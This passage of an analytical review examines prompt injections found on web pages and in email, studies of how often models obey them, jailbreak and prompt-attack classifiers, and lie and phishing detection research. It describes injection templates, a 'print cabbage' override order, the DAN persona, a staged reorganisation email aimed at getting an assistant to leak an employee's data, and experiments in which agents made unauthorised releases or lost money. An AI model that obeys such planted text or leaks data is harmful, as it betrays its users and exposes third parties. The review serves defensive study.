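Most of the injections were copies or near-copies. The researchers sorted them into 363 templates, of which 54 covered 95% of cases. The most common template, with 3,504 instances, is an instruction for the model to return random numbers. A high count doesn't always mean that many people use a template, because one website can contain thousands of pages. Four of the ten templates found on the most pages appeared on only one host (roughly, one website).

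Of the planted instructions, 99% directly ordered the model to drop its current task. Jailbreak-style language, such as telling the model that its restrictions no longer apply, appeared in 43%, and about 19% used what Khodayari and Acharya call "authority pressure".

### Site owners who write injections

Nearly four in five injections were in content from the site's operator, and many were defensive. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted work, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots. In one of the latter, an employer tells any AI preparing a job application to begin it by admitting that it is a bot, and asks human readers to ignore the instruction. This is a trap for the applicant's software, but few people would call it fraud.

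The largest group, with 8,469 injections, is meant to make the model produce garbage. Khodayari and Acharya class these injections as offensive, but some may also be defensive, since a site owner who tells visiting AI systems to return random numbers may only want to stop them from collecting the site's content. In research on phishing emails, the sender's bad intentions are rarely in doubt, but a planted instruction may come from a vandal, a prankster or an annoyed blogger.

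Outright theft was very rare. Only 13 injections tried to extract secrets, such as passwords for other software or the model's own system prompt.

### Authority pressure by purpose

The label "authority pressure" covers text that uses urgency or authority to enforce compliance, so it combines two influence cues that phishing researchers usually count separately. How often it appears depends heavily on the purpose of the injection. An injection with more than one purpose can appear in more than one row of the table.

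| Purpose | Injections | With authority pressure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce garbage | 8,469 | 517 | 6% |
| Override with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 1,684 | 64% |
| Make an AI reveal itself by its reply | 2,499 | 587 | 23% |
| Protect personal information | 2,141 | 87 | 4% |
| Protect copyright | 2,051 | 358 | 17% |
| Promote content or a product | 1,040 | 279 | 27% |
| Get the page cited as a source | 542 | 0 | 0% |
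| Get a positive review | 502 | 275 | 55% |

Authors who demanded a positive review used authority pressure about nine times as often as authors who wanted garbage output. One possible reason is that authors may feel some need to justify asking the model to do its job in a biased way, whereas garbage output only requires the model to stop doing its job.

The rest of the table fits that explanation less well. Injections with no clear purpose have the highest share. The rows for reviews and promotion also aren't independent of each other as evidence, because at least 256 of the injections with authority pressure appear in both.

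The zero for citations is odd, because nearly all of those 542 injections come from one website whose text calls each page the authoritative source on its subject and tells the model not to trust any other. That is plainly an authority claim, even though it sets no deadline. An automatic classifier assigned the labels, and the researchers reviewed only the ones it had assigned. Their review would have removed false labels but not added missing ones, so the true share of authority claims is probably higher than 19%.

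### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and Acharya also tested whether the injections worked. They chose 100 different injections at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of these 5,200 runs, or 1.6%.

The highest rate of following the injection was 8%, for the three smallest models when they read the page as plain text. Plain text removes the markup showing that a passage is hidden from human readers. The two closed commercial models followed the injection in 5 of 800 runs, or 0.6%. In six runs, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and then followed it.

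These figures don't measure the danger to an agent that can spend money or send email, because the models only wrote summaries. Some rates are also low because runs failed, rather than because the models resisted the planted instructions. When the researchers supplied the server's full raw response, about a quarter of the runs ended in an error because the text was too long for some models.

### What Unit 42 counts as social engineering

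Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026. The group sorted the cases of planted instructions in its monitoring data by the method each used to get around a model's safeguards. Social engineering accounted for 85.2% of cases, and the next largest category, inserting code-like syntax, accounted for 7.0%.

Some of its examples use false approvals and false emergencies, tactics familiar from frauds against people. A page that advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount contained 24 injection attempts aimed at AI systems that review advertisements. The hidden text claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement. Another page told shopping agents that buying a pair of running shoes was part of a critical test, which they would fail unless they acted immediately.

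Other examples contain no persuasion. Unit 42 labels all twelve cases it describes in detail as social engineering, including a hidden command to delete a database and an order to ignore all instructions and print the word "cabbage" five million times. The cabbage order includes no reason, claimed identity or deadline. Khodayari and Acharya use the same order as an example of an attempt to disrupt a system.

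Unit 42 defines social engineering as presenting a malicious instruction as legitimate, urgent or in line with the user's goals. The cabbage order doesn't fit this definition. In practice, Unit 42 seems to apply the label to almost anything written in ordinary sentences rather than encoded, split up or disguised as code. The 85.2% figure may therefore mean little more than that attackers usually address models in plain language.

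The two collections could be quite similar, since the most common aim in both was to make the model produce useless output. But visible text was the most common form of delivery in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%, while about 87% of the injections in the other study were invisible to people. Unit 42 doesn't give the number of cases behind its percentages, which makes a closer comparison difficult.

*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) proposes a stricter definition of social engineering against AI agents. The sender must intend to divert the agent from what its user has authorised, must mislead it about something that matters, and must rely on a social cue such as credibility, authority or obligation, so authority language alone is not enough. The false compliance approval and the cabbage order are both prompt injections, but only the approval meets this definition.

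The broader use is defensible, because any planted instruction deceives through its placement, as the line hidden in the CV did. But the stricter definition is more useful for studying wording, because it separates messages that contain influence cues from those that don't.

### What a search for known phrases misses

The 99% figure also needs care because Khodayari and Acharya found their cases by searching for known injection phrases. Many of those phrases order a model to ignore its instructions, so almost everything they found was bound to contain such an order. Similarly, a collection of phishing emails found by searching for "dear valued customer" would make it seem that nearly all phishing uses a generic greeting.

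A polite message that never told the model to ignore anything would probably not have matched. The researchers acknowledge this and call their count a lower bound on explicit injections, which may miss implicit, disguised and non-English ones. The count is good evidence that crude injections are common among those easily found on the web, but not that attackers rarely use persuasion.

Microsoft (2026) found a kind of planted instruction that such a search could easily miss. Some companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites that also sends the assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft identified more than 50 different prompts like this from 31 companies in 14 industries. The wording it quotes sounds like a preference a user might really have and contains no command to ignore anything.

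Google's scan of the web, described in April 2026, has the same blind spot. The company searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages, for popular injection phrases. Its Gemini model then judged whether the text belonged on the page, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, and many were educational material about prompt injection. Unit 42's article would be hard for a simple phrase search to classify because it quotes attack wording and opens with a note telling AI agents not to follow the commands it describes.

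Among the real injections, Google found pranks, attempts to win recommendations from AI assistants, attempts to keep AI agents away, and simple requests for useful context in a summary. A smaller number were meant to steal data or delete files, and most of these looked like experiments by individuals. These malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Google reports growth of 32% in three months but gives no counts, so the rise could be from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The scan also can't show whether attackers are moving to subtler wording, because the initial search would miss it.

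The security company Forcepoint ran a similar search at about the same time and found attempts at financial fraud, including one with complete instructions for a PayPal payment. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. Neither company found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

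### An email about a reorganisation

Instructions planted in private emails may look quite different from those on public web pages. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) includes an email attack that outside security researchers reported to the company in 2025. The email reads like a dull message from a colleague about a reorganisation, and it targets someone whose AI assistant reads their inbox.

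| Part of the email | Cue | Equivalent in fraud against people |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions documents that the recipient supposedly raised in a meeting the week before | Shared history | A caller who refers to an earlier conversation |
| Lists several office tasks, most of them harmless | Routine work | A fake invoice among ordinary paperwork |
| States that the assistant has full permission to process employee records | Authority claim | A caller who says that a manager has already approved the request |
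| Describes the destination for the data as a compliance system | Official-sounding purpose | A fake security check by a bank |

The sender asks the assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside site. The printed text never tells the model to ignore its instructions. The email contains no threat, and its only deadline is for a harmless task, completing some job descriptions. Its tone resembles that of the Clorox call.

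Most of these cues would do little to identify an attack, because real colleagues routinely refer to meetings, list tasks and mention compliance. The claim of permission is more suspicious, since people don't usually tell colleagues what their software is allowed to do. This sign may become weaker as assistants spread and people write emails with them in mind.

OpenAI says the attack worked in 50% of tests. In every test, the user made the same request, asking the assistant to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about a process for new employees. An email about employee records fit that request closely, much as a good phishing email fits the recipient's job. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) also found that planted text diverted agents more often when it referred to the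 user's task.

The 50% figure is hard to generalise. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tests or report results for a version of the email without the shared history or the claim of permission. Readers therefore can't tell which cue mattered, or whether a blunt request would have worked as well. OpenAI also chose to publish this example, and it says most of the attempts it knows of to make ChatGPT send private information to outsiders fail because the model refuses.

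OpenAI nevertheless argues that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and that filters usually miss the fully developed ones. It gives no figures for the trend, but its view deserves some weight because it sees attacks on its own products that never appear on a public web page.

### A test of the appeal to shared history

Boots ran an experiment that comes close to isolating one of the email's cues, the appeal to an earlier agreement. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, agreed to help prepare a briefing document. Another agent later asked it to release the document outside the organisation, which the user had not approved. In 60 matched pairs of trials, the model made an unauthorised request 43.3% of the time without an appeal to the earlier agreement and 96.7% of the time with one.

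The control message makes this apparently powerful effect of commitment harder to interpret. The treatment message appealed to the agreement, while the control message asked the model to review the proposal on its merits, which could have made it more careful. In a further condition with no earlier agreement, the model made an unauthorised request in all 60 trials. The appeal may therefore have cancelled some caution that the agreement and the control message had created, without making the model more compliant than it would have been anyway. The matched controls in the experiment by Meincke and colleagues raised a similar doubt.

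Boots also added a claim of authority to some requests and saw no difference in the model's unauthorised requests. The model was already making these in every trial without the claim, so the result provides very little evidence about the effect of authority.

### Crude text in the counts, plausible text in the losses

Crude injections would probably dominate a count of web pages even if persuasion worked better. A page's author is writing for any machine that visits, and an order to print nonsense requires no knowledge of the user's task. Leaving the order in place takes no effort, and about two-thirds of the archived pages that Khodayari and Acharya checked already contained an injection a year earlier. A plausible email takes more preparation and goes to a private inbox that no web archive includes, so a count of web pages would miss it, just as a count of phishing emails would have missed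 the Clorox call.

The consequences also differ. If commercial models read 10,000 crude injections and followed 0.6% of them, most of the 60 successes would only produce useless summaries. One successful email could make an agent send an employee's personal details to a criminal. Still, the 0.6% and the 50% come from different models, tasks and methods of selection, so they don't show that plausible text is about 80 times as effective as crude text.

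*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by testing the same agents against both kinds of text. A language model played a fraudster, for example by posing as someone the user trusted, and exchanged messages with an AI agent that controlled simulated payment, shopping and work apps. The fraudster used deception alone in one condition and added crude orders to ignore the safety rules in the other. An attack succeeded if the agent lost money or leaked sensitive information.

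On the Chinese-language tasks, adding the crude orders reduced the success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 from 35.0% to 15.6%, but raised it against GPT-6 from 16.9% to 42.5%. The rate rose on eight of the eleven models and fell on three, so a developer can't assume that a model that resists one kind of attack will resist the other. He and colleagues think that Opus 4.6 became more defensive when it detected the injection, which would resemble how some reasoning models react when they detect flattery.

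Success rates also don't measure how much money is lost. Against Qwen3.6-Plus, the attacks succeeded about equally often with and without the crude orders, at 76.9% and 75.6%, but the average loss per task was 674 yuan with them and 3,094 yuan without them. Average losses were lower with the crude orders on nine of the eleven models. The deceptive conversations began with small payments and moved on to larger ones. He and colleagues suggest that the crude orders interrupted this escalation, because the agent either paid a small sum quickly or refused before the fraudster could make the larger requests.

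## Detecting lies and scams from wording

Crude injections are fairly easy to recognise, but a plausible message from a fraudster may contain no order, threat or stock phrase for a filter to match. A detector could still catch it if liars chose their words differently from people who tell the truth. Psychologists have searched for such differences for decades, and most of those they have found are small.

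### How well people spot lies

People detect lies only slightly better than chance. Hauch (2015), in *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues*, cites an analysis by Bond and DePaulo of more than 24,000 judgments, of which 54% were correct. People recognised about 48% of the lies and 61% of the true statements. That is a false-alarm rate of about 39%, so a lie was only about 1.2 times as likely as a true statement to be called a lie.

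*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) found that people miss lies more because there are few good signs than because they look for the wrong ones. Many people do look for the wrong ones. When people in 75 countries were asked how to recognise a liar, the most common answer was that liars avoid eye contact, which is a poor guide. But if good signs are that scarce, telling people which cues to use can't help them much.

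A 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues combined studies of possible signs of lying, including wording, gestures and tone of voice. The median effect size was 0.10, meaning that liars and truth-tellers differed by a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals vary. Someone who used a cue of this size to sort equal numbers of lies and truths would be right about 52% of the time, even with the best possible cut-off.

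### Counting words by category

Many later studies used software to do the counting. The most common program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), has a dictionary that assigns words to categories such as anger, certainty or first-person pronouns. It reports each category as a share of all the words in a text. A 50-word message whose only certainty words are one "always" and one "never" has a certainty score of 4%. The program ignores context, so "I'm never sure" can add to the certainty score.

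*Are computers effective lie detectors?* (Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2015) combined 44 studies that used such programs, covering 79 linguistic cues. The table gives some of the average differences between lies and truths, taken from the version in Hauch's dissertation. The last column shows how often the best cut-off on each cue alone would tell lies from truths correctly, assuming equal numbers of each and bell-shaped distributions.

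| Cue | In lies | Effect size | Correct with this cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of content words | Lower | 0.48 | 59% |
| Anger words | More | 0.27 | 55% |
| Number of words | Fewer | 0.24 | 55% |
| Exclusive words ("but", "without") | Fewer | 0.24 | 55% |
| Negations | More | 0.15 | 53% |
| First-person pronouns | Fewer | 0.14 | 53% |
| Tentative words ("perhaps") | Fewer | 0.13 | 53% |
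| Sensory words | Fewer | 0.06 | 51% |
| Writing errors | No reliable difference | – | – |

Hauch and colleagues had predicted most of these differences from theories about the liar's state of mind. Inventing a story is hard work, so liars should tell shorter and simpler ones. They may also feel guilty or angry, and may avoid "I" to distance themselves from what they say. Contrary to the prediction, truth-tellers hedged slightly more than liars. Perhaps liars avoid hedging because they think it makes them less credible.

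Combining several cues would help a detector if each carried different information. But a liar who tells a shorter story will probably also use fewer exclusive words and sensory details, so combining these cues may help less than the table suggests.

### Whether the cues hold across topics and speakers

Many cues depend heavily on the kind of lie. Liars used "I" and similar words less than truth-tellers did when describing negative events (by 0.27 standard deviations), but more when describing neutral ones (by 0.25). A detector trained on accounts of crimes would therefore get the direction wrong when applied to accounts of holidays.

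Liars used fewer words than truth-tellers, by 0.33 standard deviations in handwritten accounts but only 0.10 in typed ones. Hauch suggests that typing gives liars a chance to edit, and cites a keystroke-logging study in which people revised their answers more when lying. This would make lies harder to detect in email, where the sender can revise freely and the recipient sees only the finished text.

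There is less evidence about differences between speakers, because 40 of the 44 studies used accounts in English. In one study of two cultural groups, North African participants used first-person pronouns most often when lying, while White British participants used them most often when telling the truth. Highly motivated liars shortened their accounts less than unmotivated ones did, but few studies had highly motivated participants, and fraudsters are presumably more motivated than students in a laboratory.

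### Reasons to distrust the larger effects

Timothy Luke argues in *Lessons From Pinocchio* that even the published effects may greatly exaggerate the real ones, because of publication bias, small samples and the few estimates available for many cues. Suppose the true difference between liars and truth-tellers on a cue is 0.10 standard deviations, and a researcher compares 50 of each. The result will usually count as statistically significant only if the measured difference is about 0.4 or more. If journals publish only significant results, every published study that gets the direction right will overstate the effect at least about fourfold.

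Luke concluded from simulations that the existing research can't establish whether any particular cue to lying is real. An example from the meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues fits his argument. Liars talked less than truth-tellers by 0.35 standard deviations in the four studies that measured talking time, but the length of their answers, a very similar cue, differed by only 0.03 across 49 studies.

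Hauch, however, thinks publication bias is unlikely to threaten the conclusions, because seven of the twelve cues for which published and unpublished studies differed had larger effects in the unpublished ones. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't address selective reporting within a study. Seven of the 44 studies reported only their significant findings, and Hauch and colleagues had to exclude more than 50 others, mostly because they lacked the necessary data. If researchers tended to leave out the cues that didn't work, the average effects would still be too high.

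*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) tested linguistic cues and language models on German and English texts in which people argued for claims they either believed or did not believe. The usual cues were almost unrelated to deception in these texts. Some language models that had done well on older collections of lies performed close to chance. Their earlier success may have come more from the topics and instructions in those collections than from any trace of lying.

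This research is also hard to apply to scams because the theories behind the cues concern someone who is making up a story under mental strain, perhaps with a bad conscience. A phisher can write a template once, at leisure, and send it to 10,000 people. If a language model writes the template, there is no reason to expect it to show signs of a human liar's guilt or overtaxed memory. A phone fraudster who has to answer unexpected questions more closely resembles the liars in laboratory studies, but even he may be using a script he has used hundreds of times.

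### Word categories in phishing emails

Xu and Rajivan (2023), in *Determining psycholinguistic features of deception in phishing messages*, analyzed emails from a laboratory study in which some participants played the phisher and others tried to tell phishing from legitimate messages. Most of the pretend phishers posed as someone familiar to the recipient and set a deadline. Xu and Rajivan counted word categories in the emails with LIWC, then used a form of regression that shrinks the weight of unhelpful predictors to find which categories were associated with the readers' mistakes.

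Emails with more words expressing certainty, such as "always" and "never", and more words about work deceived readers more often. Emails with more words about achievement or reward, such as "win" and "cash", deceived them less often, apparently because readers associate these words with scams. The result for work words agrees with the NIST exercises, in which emails that fitted the recipient's job got the most clicks.

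Certainty words show why a cue's persuasiveness and its usefulness for detecting deception need separate tests. Hauch and colleagues found no reliable difference in how often liars and truth-tellers use certainty words, yet these words predicted which phishing emails would deceive people. By contrast, a filter that looked for reward words such as "cash" could catch a lot of phishing, but readers may already recognise much of it.

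The participants who wrote these emails were not criminals, and real attackers may choose different words. A word category may also reflect some other feature of the message. An email with many work-related words probably has a story about work, and changing the words without changing the story might make little difference.

### How scam classifiers use text

A classifier learns from examples that someone has already marked as malicious or honest. It first has to turn each message into numbers, which is commonly done in one of three ways. The line in the fictional Fernhollow message that threatened to close any mailbox not checked by Friday can serve as an example.

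The simplest method uses the words themselves, giving more weight to words that are frequent in one message but rare in others. In a warning that mailboxes will close on Friday, "mailboxes" and "close" might each make the classifier more likely to flag the message. Another method first estimates which influence principles the message uses, so this warning would score high for scarcity even if the sender replaced "Friday" with "the end of the week". A third uses an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that a language model computes from the text. Messages with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers, even when they share few words.

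Tooher and Lallie used the second method. Their system scores an email on how strongly it uses each of Cialdini's six original principles, then passes the scores to a small neural network that decides whether the email is phishing. It was right 94% of the time on their dataset. This is a strong result for a detector that uses only six scores, and the scores partly explain each alarm. But the phishing emails in the dataset were synthetic, so the figure doesn't show how well the system would do on emails written by criminals.

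Shahriar, Mukherjee and Gnawali, in *Improving Phishing Detection via Psychological Trait Scoring* (2022), combined embeddings with scores for urgency, fear and desire. One author labelled a tenth of the phishing emails in the main training set by hand, and models trained on those labels scored the rest. The best version of the detector correctly classified 97.5% of 4,300 emails from the same source as its training data. Its accuracy fell to 88.0% on 326 emails from elsewhere, half of them phishing warnings from three American universities and half honest emails from the energy company Enron.

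The rise in false alarms was more serious than the fall in accuracy suggests. Shahriar and colleagues don't state the false-alarm rates, but their other figures imply them. The rate was at most 3% on the original test. On the new emails, the detector missed 23 of 163 phishing emails and flagged 16 of 163 honest ones, a false-alarm rate of about 10%. Because most email is honest, a filter with that rate would raise more false alarms than correct ones.

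The persuasion scores added little on the new emails. Without them, the same detector classified 87.4% of the 326 emails correctly, two fewer than with them. The embeddings may already have contained most of the information about urgency and fear. Legitimate emails even tended to have higher desire scores than phishing emails. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that their phishing examples contained too few offers for the model to learn from.

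Commercial filters vary much more than these results suggest. Tooher and Lallie cite a test by Opara and colleagues in which Outlook flagged 4% of phishing emails written by GPT-4o, while Yahoo blocked 90%. Commercial filters can use the sender's address and history as well as the wording, so the gap may not reflect how well each one analyzes text. Judging which filter is better would also require their false-alarm rates.

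### Scam calls unfold too slowly for a single verdict

Classifiers for scam calls can apply the same methods to a transcript. To be useful, though, they have to decide before the victim sends any money, while the caller is still building trust and, as Carter found, trying not to cause alarm.

In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored the influence principles in scam calls written by language models. On a scale from 0 to 1, authority stayed above 0.9 throughout the caller's first six malicious turns. Reciprocity rose from 0.24 in the first turn to 0.61 in the sixth, often through offers of help, such as a transfer to a supervisor. A detector triggered by such offers would catch the scam late, while one triggered by authority would presumably also flag many genuine calls from banks.

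These dialogues were generated, and a model's scores for influence principles are only estimates. Chen and colleagues also warn that little public data exists on scam calls and text messages. Good results on a few collections of transcripts may therefore be weak evidence that a classifier can detect calls with other stories. Researchers have also found that AI rewriting can make scam transcripts harder for classifiers to recognise.

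### What AI removes from a phishing email

Chen and colleagues reviewed 56 studies of phishing by language models. The clearest change is in surface cues. AI-written phishing has fewer spelling and grammar mistakes and less punctuation, and its sentence lengths and range of vocabulary are closer to those of real business letters. Most of the older emails that Zielinska and colleagues studied had grammar mistakes, so readers lose what used to be one of the easiest signs to notice.

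Some models leave small imperfections in their text, which may make an email seem more authentic. But these mistakes are no longer much evidence of whether a criminal wrote it, since honest people make them too. If honest senders also use AI to tidy their emails, a detector that learns to recognise AI style will flag their emails along with the criminals'.

Influence principles are more common in AI-written phishing than in human-written phishing. According to the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, human phishers rely mainly on authority and scarcity, while models more often combine these with other principles, such as consistency. This might make AI-written phishing easier to catch, at least for a classifier like Tooher and Lallie's.

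Persuasive wording doesn't seem to distinguish phishing from honest email when language models write both, because models also make honest emails more persuasive. Chen and colleagues used an automatic labeller to score 21 pairs of influence principles (including each principle paired with itself) in both phishing and honest messages. Most earlier counts of phishing emails lacked this comparison. In human-written text, all the pairs they report scored higher in phishing. A randomly chosen phishing email would outscore a randomly chosen honest one about 55% to 65% of the time, depending on the pair, counting ties as half.

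In AI-written text, only two of the 21 pairs still scored reliably higher in phishing, and the corresponding figure for those was about 52%. Twelve pairs scored slightly higher in honest messages, and seven showed no significant difference. When AI did the writing, the score for liking paired with itself rose by 0.70 in phishing and by 0.81 in honest email. Influence principles thus became more common but less useful for identifying phishing.

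The result depends on the labeller and on which honest emails the public datasets contain. For example, a dataset full of AI-written marketing would make honest email look unusually persuasive. Even so, a detector that only counts influence cues will probably become less useful as more honest senders use a model to write their emails.

### Ten detectors on rewritten messages

Chen and colleagues also tested ten existing detectors, five from academic research and five from industry, without retraining them. They scored each on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Nine of the ten did worse on AI-written messages than on human-written ones. The table shows four of them. The last two columns use the same 1,600 phishing messages, which a model had rewritten either by replacing words with synonyms or by rewording them more freely.

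| Detector | Human-written | AI-written, all | Synonyms replaced | Freely rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| ScamLLM | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Email Agent | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The first two columns don't isolate the effect of AI, because the human-written and AI-written messages came from different datasets, which, as Chen and colleagues point out, could differ in topic, age or label quality. The last two columns are better evidence, since the phishing attempts are the same and only the rewriting differs. SecureNet performed fairly well on messages reworded with synonyms but much worse on freely rewritten ones. SpamAssassin, a long-established spam filter, did better on the freely rewritten messages. ScamLLM's collapse is weaker evidence, because its developers designed it to screen prompts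 given to a model rather than finished emails.

Detection rates also changed with the model that wrote the phishing messages, even when the prompts and procedure stayed the same. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the messages written by a DeepSeek model, while another detector, which uses an older method called XGBoost, caught 87.8%. Their overall scores were still almost identical, at about 0.20, presumably because the XGBoost detector also flagged many honest messages.

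Chen and colleagues then compared phishing messages that both SecureNet and a commercial detector, PhishingV3, had caught with those that only SecureNet had caught. Explicit urgency was 23 to 41 percentage points less common in the messages that PhishingV3 missed, depending on which model had written them. Direct references to logging in or submitting information were also less common. A conversational style made no clear difference.

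These correlations can't show that the missing urgency caused the failures, but they do suggest that some detectors depend on blunt statements of what the recipient must do. A model can phrase the same request in many ways, and a detector that recognizes only some of them will miss the rest. Chen and colleagues recommend detectors that infer the intention behind a message and what it asks for, which is sensible but harder than matching words.

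### Training people to recognise phishing

Many organisations also train employees to look for cues, and this training may help. Hauch cites a meta-analysis of 30 studies in which training people to attend to the content of a statement improved lie detection more than training them to watch behaviour or listen to the voice. But the people in those studies knew they were judging lies, while employees reading email are usually focused on their work.

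Some cues also help readers more than others. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people recognised phishing more easily when it relied on scarcity, but adding authority made their judgments less accurate. In another, an AI system made scam calls, and about half of the participants disclosed sensitive information. About a third did so despite a clear warning.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025) describes the largest recent trial of phishing training. Over eight months, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. They randomly assigned employees to a control group without training or to one of several kinds of training, which appeared when someone fell for a simulated email. This "embedded" training is popular because it reaches people just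 after they have made a mistake.

On average, the trained employees fell for phishing emails at a rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group. The story in the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for a request to update an Outlook password, while about 31% fell for an email about a supposed change to the vacation policy.

Ho and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how recently employees had completed the mandatory annual security course and whether they failed. Most people spent very little time on the embedded training, often less than a minute, which may explain part of the disappointing result. Better material might help those who read it, but an organisation can't assume that busy hospital staff will read it. The trial is therefore better evidence about training as companies usually deliver it than about what a determined student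 could learn.

Rozema and Davis found that training at an American financial technology company had no significant effect on whether employees clicked on a simulated phishing email or reported it.

Neither trial's click rate measures false alarms. An employee who ignored every email containing a link would get a perfect score but miss real invoices and schedule changes. To find out whether training improves judgment or only makes people more suspicious, researchers would also have to send honest messages that look a little like phishing and count how often employees report or delete them.

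## Detecting manipulative prompts from wording

Companies that run language models often use a classifier to screen prompts for attacks, much as email providers screen messages for phishing. Many published classifiers catch well over 90% of attacks when the test prompts come from the same sources as the training examples. They do worse on prompts from other sources, and several flag harmless prompts because they contain a word or two that attackers also use.

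### What a prompt classifier does

In the usual design, described by Shire and Kim (2026) in *PIDS-Bench*, a classifier takes one piece of text, either a user's message or a document that an agent has retrieved, and scores how likely it is to be an attack. The system blocks the text if the score exceeds a threshold and otherwise passes it to the model unchanged. The classifier has no access to the model's answer or to earlier requests. If such a classifier had screened the claim about a capture-the-flag competition, it would have had no record that Gemini had just refused the same attacker.

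Like a scam classifier, a prompt classifier learns from labelled examples. Shire and Kim's collection has 35,000 examples, slightly more than half of them attacks. Most of the harmless prompts are paraphrases of instructions from public datasets for training chatbots. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives an example from one such dataset, a question about the difference between hardwood and softwood. A classifier can distinguish that question from an order to ignore all previous instructions without being able to recognise manipulation.

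Some detectors use a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt, instead of the prompt's text. Most of these detectors also depend on labelled examples, so they can have the same weaknesses as text-based detectors.

### Company names, ethics and DAN

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers on 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 other prompts. The best, a fine-tuned version of the small language model BERT, caught 98.3% of jailbreaks. But a classifier that weighed only individual words caught 95.7%, so the jailbreaks and the other prompts must have quite different vocabularies.

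Hawkins and colleagues then used a keyword program to find the typical words of each class. In the jailbreaks, it picked out "ChatGPT" 237 times, "OpenAI" 107 times, "DAN" 62 times and "ethics" 44 times. Both classes mentioned ChatGPT, but jailbreaks were more likely to name its developer, OpenAI, or to discuss ethics. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that explicit talk about a model's developer and its rules could signal jailbreak intent.

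Some of these words seem more specific to one collection. DAN, short for "do anything now", is a persona that jailbreak authors copied from one another, and an attacker loses nothing by dropping it. "OpenAI" mainly shows whose model the authors were attacking, and someone attacking Claude would have little reason to write it. Talk of ethics may last longer, since an attacker who wants a model to set aside its rules has some reason to mention them, though a philosophy student might also mention ethics.

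The list contains almost no influence cues. None of the 20 most common keywords expresses urgency or flattery, and only "developer" might be part of a claim to authority. The attackers in Talos's logs mostly said that they owned their targets or had permission to test them, and they could usually have said so without any of these keywords.

The comparison prompts are also unusual. About 95% of the jailbreaks, and all of the other prompts, came from the JailbreakHub collection. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) found its labels inaccurate and had to relabel the jailbreaks by hand. They also point out that its harmless prompts come from prompt-engineering forums and don't represent what people type to a chatbot. The keywords therefore separate jailbreaks from other prompts that people shared online. Hawkins and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, so it is unknown how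 reliably the keywords indicate a jailbreak in ordinary use.

### New datasets and new kinds of attack

Hawkins and colleagues also tested whether their classifier could recognise a type of jailbreak left out of its training. It caught 92% to 100% of the prompts, depending on the type. It did worst on "ethical appeals", which give the model a moral argument for breaking its rules and are the closest of the five types to ordinary persuasion. However, the test was probably too easy, because some ethical appeals may have stayed in the training data under another label. The researchers had labelled only ten ethical appeals by hand and used another classifier, with an accuracy somewhat above 80%, to label the rest.

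It is harder to classify prompts from a dataset that was left out of training. Fomin trained classifiers on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. A score of 1 means that a classifier ranks every attack above every harmless prompt, and 0.5 is chance. The classifiers scored 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but 0.912 when Fomin tested each dataset with a classifier trained without it.

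Accuracy fell more on some individual datasets than it did overall. On one dataset of attacks, it dropped from 99.5% to 79.4%. On the Enron emails, which are all harmless, it dropped from 99.2% to 82.6%, so the false-alarm rate rose from about 1% to about 17%.

One likely reason is that the datasets are easy to recognise. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could do well by learning, for example, that anything resembling an Enron email is harmless. Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the whole gap, because removing 14 of them barely changed the score.

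Classifiers trained on a single dataset can perform poorly on others. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports that a standard classifier trained on one dataset flagged an average of 47% of the harmless prompts in other datasets and missed 17% of the attacks. The paper's own method flagged only 33% of the harmless prompts but missed 26% of the attacks.

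Piet and colleagues tested jailbreak detection over time, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own verdicts kept the miss rate at 0.3%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The retraining worked because most jailbreaks changed gradually, and Piet and colleagues warn that it fails against completely new ones. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector.

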